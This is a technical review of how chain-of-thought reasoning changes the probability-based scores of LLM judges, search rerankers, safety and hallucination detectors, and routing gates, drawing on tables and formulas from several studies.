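The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench. In each of the 2,985 RewardBench pairs, one response is known to be better. For MT-Bench, the researchers measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs with unanimous human verdicts. The judges either gave a score immediately or wrote a short explanation first, and a tie counted as half right. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately. The accuracy before each arrow is for the direct prompt, and the accuracy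 after it is for the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Judge | Accuracy using the mode (%) | Accuracy using the mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 → 69.6 | 79.3 → 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.1 → 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 → 64.3 | 75.2 → 64.6 |

On average, reasoning lowered performance by 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Most of the loss therefore came from changes to the rest of the distribution, which the mode leaves out.

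Reasoning also made the distributions narrower. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original nine-point scale (from 0.103 to 0.039 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Wang and colleagues measured the spread for GPT-4o and Llama, and it fell in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and type of judgement.

But the loss of spread can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o lost more than half of its spread but only 0.6 points of accuracy, while Llama lost about two fifths of its spread and 6.6 points. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean, however small the difference, so a narrow distribution can still rank responses correctly as long as the small probabilities that remain still depend on quality.

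The tied pairs, where both responses had the same mode, can be used to check this. On these pairs, the mean from the direct prompt picked the better response 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o. After reasoning, it did so 60% and 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Llama's modes tied on 35% of pairs with the direct prompt and 27% with reasoning, so breaking the ties should add about 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points of accuracy without reasoning and 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 points with it. The mean's actual advantage over the mode was 7.1 and 3.1 points, so nearly all of it came from ties. The comparison is rough because the tied pairs aren't the same under the two prompts.

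Direct scoring beat reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean. These comparisons covered both benchmarks and included judges scoring responses separately and side by side. Several of the exceptions came from GPT-4o, which did better with reasoning on three of the five sets of questions when it scored responses separately.

Some of the harm from reasoning comes from scoring on a coarse scale. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's mean became slightly more accurate with reasoning than without, by 0.7 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on MT-Bench. Llama's loss from reasoning on RewardBench shrank from 6.6 points to 3.4. This is likely because a judge that commits to one number can still give two answers slightly different scores on a finer scale, such as 83 and 86.

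The experiment used one chain-of-thought prompt for each type of judgement and one chain per verdict. Wang and colleagues note that they didn't test longer reasoning or averages over many chains.

### When the judge has to compare

When judges read both responses and named the better one without scoring either, reasoning helped all three small models, even with the mean of the distribution. On RewardBench, Llama's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.2%, Mistral's from 59.1% to 63.9% and Prometheus's from 48.8% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it difficult to compare two long responses, so reasoning helps more than the loss of detail in the distribution hurts. Prometheus's gain may also have another cause, since its accuracy without reasoning on MT-Bench was 33.4%, well below chance, which suggests that the direct prompt failed in some systematic way. Llama still did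 best by scoring each response separately without reasoning, at 79.3%.

When GPT-4o reasoned before making a comparison, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on RewardBench but rose from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, reasoning also increased the mean squared error between the judge's preference and the average human verdict from 0.101 to 0.136, a measure that included pairs on which people disagreed. Reasoning therefore helped GPT-4o pick the winner on MT-Bench but made its preference a less accurate measure of how clear the win was.

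Probabilities read after chain-of-thought reasoning can still carry a good deal of information about the strength of a preference. Model judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts from the two orders cancel out when combined, but averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict lets the stronger preference decide. For Llama with a chain-of-thought prompt and the option of declaring a tie, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

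Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that seems to contradict the results on scoring. They tested three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench with the models' built-in reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy across the benchmark's four parts from 79% to 90%. The gains were greatest on the reasoning questions (77% to 96%) and on a set of difficult chat responses (60% to 79%). Reasoning also raised the agreement between verdicts when the two responses swapped places, from 83% to 91%.

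Both studies can be right. Jayarao and colleagues used the models' written verdicts and not their token probabilities, so their experiment can't detect a loss of detail in the distribution. They also asked for comparisons, a task where Wang and colleagues found that reasoning helps small models. The Qwen3 models were trained to reason, whereas Wang and colleagues prompted ordinary models to explain themselves briefly. Neither study shows whether the mean of the distribution would still beat the written verdict for a judge trained to reason.

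### Ranking search results

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast program finds perhaps 100 candidate passages, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in order. A pointwise reranker reads the query with one passage at a time and predicts "true" or "false" for whether the passage is relevant. The system then sorts the passages by the probability of "true", rescaled like a verification score so that the probabilities of the two words add up to one. The order therefore depends on differences in that probability even among passages that are all relevant.

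The usual measure of quality is NDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results. Its numerator is

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g_i$ grows with the relevance grade that human assessors gave the passage in position $i$. Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1, which papers usually multiply by 100. Putting a partly relevant passage above a perfect one lowers the result even if both are relevant.

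Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained rerankers with and without reasoning on the same 386,000 examples. One version learned to predict the label directly, while the other learned to write a reasoning chain first, from chains written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also tested the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, by filling its reasoning section with a statement that it had finished thinking. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The MS MARCO column averages five sets of web search queries, and BRIGHT contains queries whose relevant passages take reasoning to find.

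| Reranker | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, BRIGHT | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 | 11.4% |
| Trained to reason | 57.4 | 27.8 | almost none |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 | 21.4% |
| Trained to reason, average of eight chains | 59.2 | 30.7 | 20% |

The last column covers one of the five MS MARCO query sets. With reasoning, about 70% of the passages scored below 0.1 and nearly all the rest scored above 0.9. Switching the reasoning off improved the ranking on both benchmarks, although the model had not been trained to answer without it.

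Switching off reasoning also made the model a worse classifier on four of the five MS MARCO sets, as measured by F1 score at a cut-off of 0.5. F1 combines the share of accepted passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are accepted. Zellinger and Thomson likewise found that reasoning improved verdicts on TruthfulQA but made the scores less useful.

One passage retrieved for a query about how to help a jammed finger compares jammed fingers with broken ones and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The reranker's reasoning chain describes the passage as "somewhat relevant" and not comprehensive, but ends with "true". The resulting score is 0.999, which doesn't reflect the partial relevance described in the chain. The version trained without reasoning gives the same passage 0.374.

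Averaging the scores of eight chains restored some intermediate scores and brought the ranking close to that of the model with its reasoning switched off. This fits the explanation that much of the missing uncertainty lies in differences between chains. But averaging took eight times the compute of a single chain and still produced a worse ranking than the reranker never trained to reason. More intermediate scores don't guarantee a better ranking, since the best reranker in the table had fewer of them than the two below it, one with reasoning switched off and the other with averaged scores.

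Reasoning isn't a disadvantage for every model. Among the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, turning it off lowered NDCG@10 on BRIGHT from 15.6 to 11.6. But a chain of thought can also push scores to the wrong extreme. *Rank1* (2025), the reasoning reranker that Jedidi and colleagues rebuilt, rejected every passage for a query about the origins of COVID-19 because none mentioned a specific market in Wuhan. When every score is close to zero, small differences determine the ranking.

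### Attempts to close the gap

Poor training could explain these results, so Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to rule it out by training seven Qwen models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reasoning chains from either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 3 Pro. Human assessors preferred Gemini's chains in 70% of a sample of 200. Direct scoring did better than reasoning first in 41 of the 42 comparisons across the seven models, two sources of chains and three benchmarks. A Llama model also ranked better without reasoning on all three benchmarks.

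Larger models narrowed the gap at first. On DL19, one of the MS MARCO query sets, the disadvantage of the Qwen3 models trained on DeepSeek-R1 chains fell from 11.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.1 at 14 billion, but was 3.6 at 32 billion. Better chains didn't consistently help, and Gemini's chains often led to worse rankings than DeepSeek-R1's. Before any training for ranking, some of the smaller models ranked better with reasoning, but the largest Qwen3 model ranked much worse.

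The researchers then tried three remedies, each aimed at a different possible cause:

- **Reinforcement learning.** They rewarded the model mainly for reaching the correct verdict, in case reasoning had made it a worse classifier.
- **Finer labels.** They trained the model to give a relevance grade from 0 to 4 as well as a true-or-false verdict. The final score was the average of the expected grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the probability of "true".
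- **A separate scorer.** One model wrote the chain, and another read the query, the passage and the chain before giving only the verdict.

The table gives NDCG@10 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on DL19 and DL20, another MS MARCO query set.

| Reranker | DL19, 8B | DL19, 14B | DL20, 8B | DL20, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.2 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 66.4 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 63.3 |
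| Reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning, with a separate scorer | 67.4 | 69.0 | 61.2 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning, with finer labels | 68.9 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Direct, with finer labels | 73.3 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the reasoning models classified passages at least as accurately as the direct models in eight of nine cases, but still ranked them slightly worse. Some of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. The 14-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.3 points on DL19, where the direct model's result had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three training runs. Those repeated runs did confirm that direct scoring outperforms the separate scorer, by 2.9 points on DL19 and 3.4 on DL20.

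With finer labels, the gap between the two kinds of reranker shrank on DL19 and DL20 at all three model sizes that Chen, Liu and colleagues tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model on DL20, it fell from 11.8 points with Gemini's chains and binary labels to 2.0. On BRIGHT, it grew slightly for the smallest model, from 4.6 to 5.4. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that finer labels improved both kinds of reranker without narrowing the gap, but their DL19 and DL20 results differ from that conclusion. Finer labels therefore seem to repair part of the damage, much as a finer scale did for the text judges, although direct scoring also benefits from them.

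The reinforcement learning experiment is a weaker test of whether training can solve the problem. Its reward depends on the verdict and the format, so placing an excellent passage above an adequate one doesn't increase it. If anything, rewarding correct verdicts trains the model to make the correct word as probable as possible. The researchers say they haven't tried training methods that directly reward a good order.

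### Is the written chain a bottleneck?

To test the effect of the chain within a single model, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write its verdict, then a rationale, then the verdict again. Both verdicts were the same word, but their logits produced different rankings. NDCG@10 was lower with the second verdict's logits than with the first's, falling from 72.7 to 68.2 on DL19, from 69.2 to 66.0 on DL20, and from 22.0 to 19.5 on BRIGHT.

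The researchers take this as proof that passing the score through the rationale weakens it. But the first verdict is in the model's context when it writes the second. Copying that word would give a probability near 1 whatever the rationale contained, which is an extreme case of implicit answer conditioning. A better control would have the model repeat its verdict after neutral text of the same length. If the ranking got just as bad, the reasoning wouldn't be the cause.

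In the experiment, the first verdict ranked passages about as well as the model trained to score directly, which reached 71.2 on DL19, 69.1 on DL20 and 23.5 on BRIGHT. A search system could therefore take its score before the rationale and still show users an explanation, though that explanation might only justify a verdict already given.

For the underlying cause, Chen, Liu and colleagues propose a bottleneck. The network's internal state holds a continuous estimate of relevance, while text consists of discrete words. Turning the estimate into words loses precision, and the final score can't recover it. They compare this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Z$ is a passage's true relevance, $X$ the query and passage, and $T$ a rationale that depends on $Z$ only through $X$, then

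$$I(Z;T) \le I(Z;X)$$

The rationale can't contain more information about relevance than the text it came from. But the inequality would limit the score only if the scorer read nothing except the rationale. In fact it reads the query and the passage as well, and for the two together

$$I(Z;X,T) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;T \mid X) = I(Z;X)$$

The last step holds because the rationale adds nothing about relevance that the query and passage didn't already determine. But it also removes nothing, since a scorer could ignore the rationale and give the same score it would have given without it. The inequality therefore doesn't explain the worse ranking. Chen, Liu and colleagues call their account heuristic and acknowledge that a scorer with freer access to the earlier text might behave differently.

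The loss must then come from how the trained model uses the text, and the training data may explain why. Cross-entropy training pushes a direct scorer towards $P(\text{true} \mid X)$, the chance that a passage like this one carries the label "true". For a borderline passage this is an intermediate value, even though every label in the data is binary. A scorer that reads the rationale $T$ learns $P(\text{true} \mid X, T)$ instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues removed Gemini's rationales whenever the verdict disagreed with the label, so every remaining rationale ends in a verdict that matches the label. The best prediction is then 0 or 1, and the model can make it by copying the verdict, without estimating how relevant the passage is.

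This would explain why better chains don't help and why a separate scorer trained on the same kind of data still ranks worse. The experiments don't test this inference directly. This also can't be the only cause, because the judges that Wang and colleagues studied had no such training and still gave narrower distributions after reasoning.

A listwise reranker avoids the true-or-false token by reading many passages together and writing out their order. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) finds that longer reasoning doesn't substantially improve these rankings. Polarised relevance scores can't be the reason, because the model doesn't score each passage.

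### Calibrated relevance scores can still rank badly

Correcting the polarised probabilities afterwards may not solve the problem, because relevance scores, too, can become better calibrated without ranking any better. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) applies temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on labelled data. On a set of shopping queries, this reduced ECE from 0.183 to 0.013, but the area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures how well the scores separate reliable decisions from unreliable ones, stayed at 0.385.

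*System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) compares ordinary rerankers with "decision models", which are trained to answer any yes-or-no question about a text with a calibrated probability. Both types were built from the same six Qwen models and neither used reasoning, so the comparison concerns only the type of training. The rerankers scored 5 to 29 points higher on NDCG@10 at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, and the two types were level at 27 billion.

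Decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than the published rerankers when the question was whether a passage answered the query. They lost that advantage under a slightly looser definition of relevance, although their rankings hardly changed. Wording alone can therefore shift calibration, which matters for studies of reasoning because chain-of-thought and direct prompts often differ in wording as well as in whether they ask for reasoning.

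### Matching how people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, and careful readers often disagree. ChaosNLI contains ambiguous examples, each labeled by 100 people. To match these readers, a model should give each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, so a probability near 1 would be wrong for most items, even on the most popular label.

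Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on three parts of ChaosNLI, with about 1,500 examples in each. MNLI and SNLI use the three labels above. αNLI asks which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a short story. The researchers compared the models' distributions with the human ones before and after reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

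$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ is the model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

The distance fell after reasoning in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions came from ByteDance's Seed-OSS. On MNLI the distance fell for six of the seven models, even though five became less likely to choose the most popular label. If reasoning simply destroyed graded information, the distance should have risen.

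To find out what the reasoning text contributes, the researchers gave every model the chains written by each of the others. With seven readers and seven sources of chains, they had 49 average results per dataset, which they split into a part due to the reader, a part due to the chains and a remainder:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

On MNLI, the source of the chains accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. All seven models had an accuracy of 0.644 when they read chains by Qwen3. But the source of the chains accounted for only 8.7% of the variance in distance from the human distribution, while the model reading them accounted for 83.3%. The source's share of the variance in distance was higher on the other datasets, at 22.2% on SNLI and 15.2% on αNLI.

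The influence on accuracy comes late in the chain. When the researchers cut the MNLI chains at three fifths of their length and asked for an answer, the chains accounted for 8.5% of the variance in accuracy. This rose to 38% at four fifths of the length, 65% at nine tenths and 99.5% at the end. Chains usually end with a stated conclusion, which the readers adopt.

Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning decides the top answer while the model's own tendencies determine how it distributes the remaining probability. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks from the percentages, which are shares of very small differences. On MNLI, all 49 average distances between the model and human distributions lie between 0.070 and 0.086. Averages can also hide changes in individual examples, because two chains could move a model's distribution in opposite directions and leave it equally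 far from the human one.

A larger problem is that the researchers calculated the distances from each option's logit divided by the sum of the logits, rather than from the models' actual probabilities, which softmax would give. They argue that this better preserves the relative preferences among options, and they report that the logits were always positive, typically above 10. But unlike softmax, their method depends on the overall level of the logits, and it makes very confident predictions look uncertain.

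Suppose 70% of people choose the first label, 20% the second and 10% the third. The table uses invented logits to show how the choice of method could reverse the result.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 20, 18, 17 | 30, 18, 16 |
| Logits divided by their sum | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.25 |
| Distance from the human distribution | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
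| Distance from the human distribution | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Reasoning brings the model closer to people when measured with the researchers' method, but it makes the model certain and takes it much further away when measured with the probabilities the model would use to choose a word. The researchers repeated one analysis with softmax, but only to check how much of the variance on MNLI came from the chains, and they used a temperature of 10, which spreads the probabilities out again. That analysis doesn't show whether the ordinary probabilities moved towards the human distribution or away from it.

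The fall in distance therefore shows at most that the logits are still compatible with human disagreement after reasoning, and that a suitable conversion might make use of them. It isn't evidence that the usual answer-token probabilities are compatible with that disagreement.

Wang and colleagues did use ordinary probabilities to look for signs of human disagreement in their judges' scores. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human verdicts, they correlated the spread of those verdicts with the spread of the judge's distribution. Adding reasoning lowered the rank correlation from 0.27 to 0.19 when GPT-4o compared two responses, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.21 when Llama scored responses separately. All four correlations are weak, but reasoning didn't remove them.

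The kind of reasoning may also matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares 60 experimental set-ups on three tasks, with several ways of obtaining a distribution from a model. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models worse at predicting disagreement, while a plain chain-of-thought prompt made models trained on human feedback better at it. Training on checkable answers rewards a model for settling on one answer, so it prepares the model poorly for questions on which people legitimately differ.

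## Can the scores decide when to answer, abstain or reason?

A system that decides which answers to trust has to compare scores from different questions, and it often needs a strict cut-off. For example, a moderation filter can act only on its highest scores, because blocking one harmless message in ten would drive users away.

The same scores can also control costs, by deciding which questions go to a larger model and which need reasoning at all.

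### Higher accuracy, fewer detections

Suppose a filter scores 1,000 unsafe messages and 1,000 harmless ones by the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". The table gives invented counts for the filter with and without reasoning.

| Score | Unsafe, no reasoning | Harmless, no reasoning | Unsafe, with reasoning | Harmless, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 10 | 850 | 150 |
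| 0.5 to 0.9 | 350 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 250 | 750 | 150 | 850 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, reasoning raises accuracy from 75% to 85%. But it can lower recall if the operator accepts a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which here means ten harmless messages. Without reasoning, a cut-off of 0.9 meets that limit and catches 400 unsafe messages, a recall of 40%. With reasoning, 150 harmless messages score above 0.9, so the operator has to raise the cut-off until only ten remain. If the scores within that top group don't help separate unsafe messages from harmless ones, the higher cut-off removes both in the same proportion, leaving about 57 unsafe messages and a recall of 6%.

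### Safety filters and hallucination detectors

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this pattern in two real tasks. In safety detection, a model decides whether a user's prompt or another model's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer. The researchers used nine test sets for safety detection and six for hallucination detection. They tested five ordinary Llama and Qwen models, three trained to reason, and three fine-tuned for one of the tasks.

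The score compared the probabilities the model gave to two labels as completions of a fixed phrase. The phrase came either straight after the question or after a reasoning chain. For models that reason by default, inserting an empty thinking section switched the reasoning off.

The table gives averages for three models on each task, in per cent. Each arrow points from the result without reasoning to the result with it. Accuracy is at a cut-off of 0.5, and the other columns give recall at three limits on the false-positive rate.

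| Task and model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 54.8 → 32.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 54.4 → 44.9 | 62.5 → 57.8 |
| Safety, QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 52.2 → 27.3 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| Hallucination, Lynx 8B (fine-tuned) | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 53.8 → 53.0 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
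| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 32B | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 | 60.0 → 55.8 | 64.1 → 65.4 |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 61.6 → 62.0 | 65.6 → 69.1 |

There are 19 such comparisons across all the models. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them but lowered recall at the 1% limit in all 19. At the 5% limit, it raised recall in five of the ten comparisons on hallucinations and in none of the nine on safety.

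With reasoning, AUROC rose for seven of the ten models on hallucination detection but fell for seven of the nine on safety, where the overall ranking usually got slightly worse. Chegini and colleagues report that reasoning generally improves AUROC and describe the damage as limited to the strictest cut-offs, which fits the hallucination results but not the safety results.

The researchers also read the score after each token of the chain. In one example, the predicted probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose towards 100%. The researchers selected cases that ended above 50%, which made some rise inevitable but did not require the scores to end near 100%.

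Reasoning can leave fewer false alarms and still make them harder to filter out. Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these mistakes and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. Yet average recall at the 1% limit fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%. (Accuracy fell too, which means that the model also missed more unsafe texts.)

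On some datasets, reasoning helped even at the strictest limit, 1%. QwQ-32B's recall there rose from 26.6% to 70.6% on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19. With reasoning, the model raised false alarms on only 2.4% of CovidQA's faithful answers at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, so a stricter cut-off had few to remove. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, the model could hardly do the task without reasoning, so its direct score couldn't be much use. Its direct answers were only 60% accurate, against 90% with reasoning, and recall at the 5% limit rose from 19.0% to 53.4%.

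On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate instead fell from 54.0% to 23.6%. The figures for single datasets are rough. CovidQA, for example, has about 500 faithful answers, so a 1% limit allows only about five false alarms.

### Confidence stated in words

Chegini and colleagues also had QwQ-32B write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and compared those numbers with the label probabilities under the same prompt. Reasoning lowered average recall on the safety sets at the 1% limit from 30.6% to 16.8% with label probabilities, but raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with the written numbers.

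The two kinds of confidence score ranked texts similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8. But a model that states its confidence uses only a few values, so many texts tie at the top and no cut-off can separate them. Without reasoning, recall with stated confidence was zero on five of the nine datasets.

The researchers conclude that token probabilities are much better for strict limits, but their results clearly support this only when the model answers directly. With reasoning, on OpenAI's moderation dataset, stated confidence scored 29.0% and token probabilities 6.7%. The prompt's wording also affected the results. QwQ-32B's label probabilities after reasoning gave a recall of 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a stated confidence, and 8.1% with the ordinary prompt.

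Telling QwQ-32B in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also raised recall at 1% on ToxicChat with reasoning, from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers still did better. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%, above either score alone. Chegini and colleagues say that this average consistently matches or beats the better of the two scores, but for Qwen2.5 32B on safety its recall was 33.0%, below the direct score's 36.1%.

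### Accept, delegate or reject

Abstaining is one use for a low score, and asking a larger model is another. Zellinger and Thomson combined the two in a chain of models ordered by size. Each model turns the probability of its chosen option into an estimated chance $\hat p$ of being right, using the log transform and Platt scaling. It then compares that estimate with two thresholds, $r$ and $a$:

- if $\hat p < r$, it rejects the question on behalf of the whole chain;
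- if $r \le \hat p < a$, it delegates the question to the next model;
- if $\hat p \ge a$, it answers.

The last model can only answer or reject, so a chain of three models has five thresholds.

Delegation isn't bound to work, because models of different sizes tend to find the same questions hard. The small model makes fewer mistakes when it keeps only the easy questions, but the large model makes more when it gets only the hard ones. Let $D$ be 1 when the small model delegates and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{\text{small}}$ and $W_{\text{large}}$ be 1 when the model in question would be wrong. Compared with delegating the same number of questions at random, the error rate changes by

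$$\Delta E = \text{Cov}(D, W_{\text{large}}) - \text{Cov}(D, W_{\text{small}})$$

Delegation beats random assignment when the small model's errors depend more strongly on the decision to delegate than the large model's errors do.

Suppose half the questions are hard. The small model is wrong on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and the large model on 5% and 25%. If the small model delegates exactly the hard half, the error rate is the average of 10% and 25%, or 17.5%. Delegating a random half gives 22.5%, which is 5 points worse. The covariance between delegation and error is 0.05 for the large model and 0.10 for the small one, and the difference equals those 5 points. If the large model also did 40 points worse on hard questions than on easy ones, delegating the hard half would be no better than delegating at random. Delegation costs less than using the large model for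 every question, but it isn't guaranteed to be as accurate, and in this example the large model alone would be wrong only 15% of the time.

Zellinger and Thomson tested a chain of Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on MMLU. Abstaining on 20% of the questions cut the largest model's error rate by 30%. The chain also matched the largest model's trade-off between errors and abstentions for less than $3 per million tokens, compared with $5 for the largest model alone. Letting small models reject questions early lowered cost by 7% and waiting time by 6% in a chain of the two smaller models.

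These figures depend on calibration because Zellinger and Thomson's formula for the error rate adds up the estimated chances of error, $1-\hat p$, on accepted questions instead of counting actual mistakes. They also searched more than 50 million threshold settings for the most efficient ones. If the estimates were too optimistic in some region, the search would favour settings that exploit it. The scores came from option probabilities read without reasoning. Given what the pair found on TruthfulQA, we can't assume the result carries over to scores read after a chain of thought.

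Because raw probabilities are weak signals, later work on routing adjusts or replaces them. *UCCI* (2026) converts them into calibrated error probabilities before applying a threshold. Calibration can't help if the score carries no information about correctness. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports this problem in small models whose average token entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, taken before the model writes anything. A chain of models using this signal matched the 91.2% accuracy of its stronger model at 17% lower cost.

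### Does a low direct score mean that reasoning will help?

The larger model in the formula could also be the same model with reasoning switched on. The system then reads a score from the direct answer and reasons only if the score is low. Because the system reads the score before any reasoning, the chain of thought can't push it towards the extremes.

But the formula shows that finding wrong direct answers isn't enough. Rearranged, it is

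$$\Delta E = -\,\text{Cov}(D,\; W_{\text{direct}} - W_{\text{reasoned}})$$

The difference in brackets is 1 when reasoning fixes a mistake, −1 when it introduces one, and 0 otherwise. A good gate has to predict this difference. A gate could use a score that identifies every wrong direct answer and still waste most of the computation if the model also gets most of those questions wrong with reasoning.

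Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, compared four scores for deciding when a model should reason: the perplexity of the direct answer, the gap between its two most likely tokens (the margin), the verification score, and confidence stated in words. They tested three models on seven datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, law, mathematics and science. They chose each threshold on a tenth of the data, aiming for accuracy within one point of always reasoning, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

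The table shows a score that worked well for each model. The last column gives the tokens saved as a share of the extra tokens that reasoning on every question would use.

| Model | Score | Questions with reasoning | Accuracy, always reasoning → gated (%) | Extra tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 68% | 79.9 → 79.1 | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | Verification | 74% | 83.8 → 82.8 | 19% |
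| Qwen3-8B | Verification | 91% | 79.1 → 78.4 | 7% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate a 25–30% reduction in reasoning for realistic use. Token use fell by less, probably because the questions a model can answer directly would have needed only short chains of thought.

No score worked for all three models. The verification score, the best choice for both Qwen models, saved almost nothing on GPT-OSS-20B, where it sent 95.5% of questions to reasoning. The margin and perplexity saved nothing on the Qwen models because their values fell within a narrow range. Stated confidence saved almost nothing on any model.

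The possible savings depended on the task as much as on the model. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could save 30–50% of the tokens on MMLU, StrategyQA and a set of puzzles about short stories, with no loss of accuracy. Little could be saved on GSM8K, because direct answers to arithmetic problems are usually wrong. More could have been saved on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, but the scores didn't separate right direct answers from wrong ones well enough.

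With a perfect detector of wrong direct answers, Qwen3-32B would have reasoned on only 32% of questions and reached 87.9% accuracy, four points above always reasoning, because it would have kept correct direct answers that reasoning would have made wrong. Some of that reasoning would still have been wasted, since Qwen3-32B got about 12% of all questions wrong in both modes. The actual gates' errors were mostly unnecessary reasoning. With thresholds set for the highest accuracy, Qwen3-32B reasoned on 44% of all questions although its direct answer was already right, and skipped reasoning that would have fixed a mistake on only 1.3%.

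### Choosing a mode before the first step

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) treats the same choice as a harder form of early exit, a family of methods that stop a chain once the model seems to have its answer. It is harder because the decision comes before the model has written any reasoning, which other early-exit methods can use. The model sees only the question and a short ready-made text, such as a statement that it has finished thinking.

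The researchers adapted six early-exit methods and added a prompt that asks the model whether it needs to reason. They tested them on three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt-based methods gave inconsistent results. One always led the model to reason. Another had the model state its confidence. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens on GSM8K by 59% and accuracy by 2.8 points, but on GPQA Diamond it lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 29.3%.

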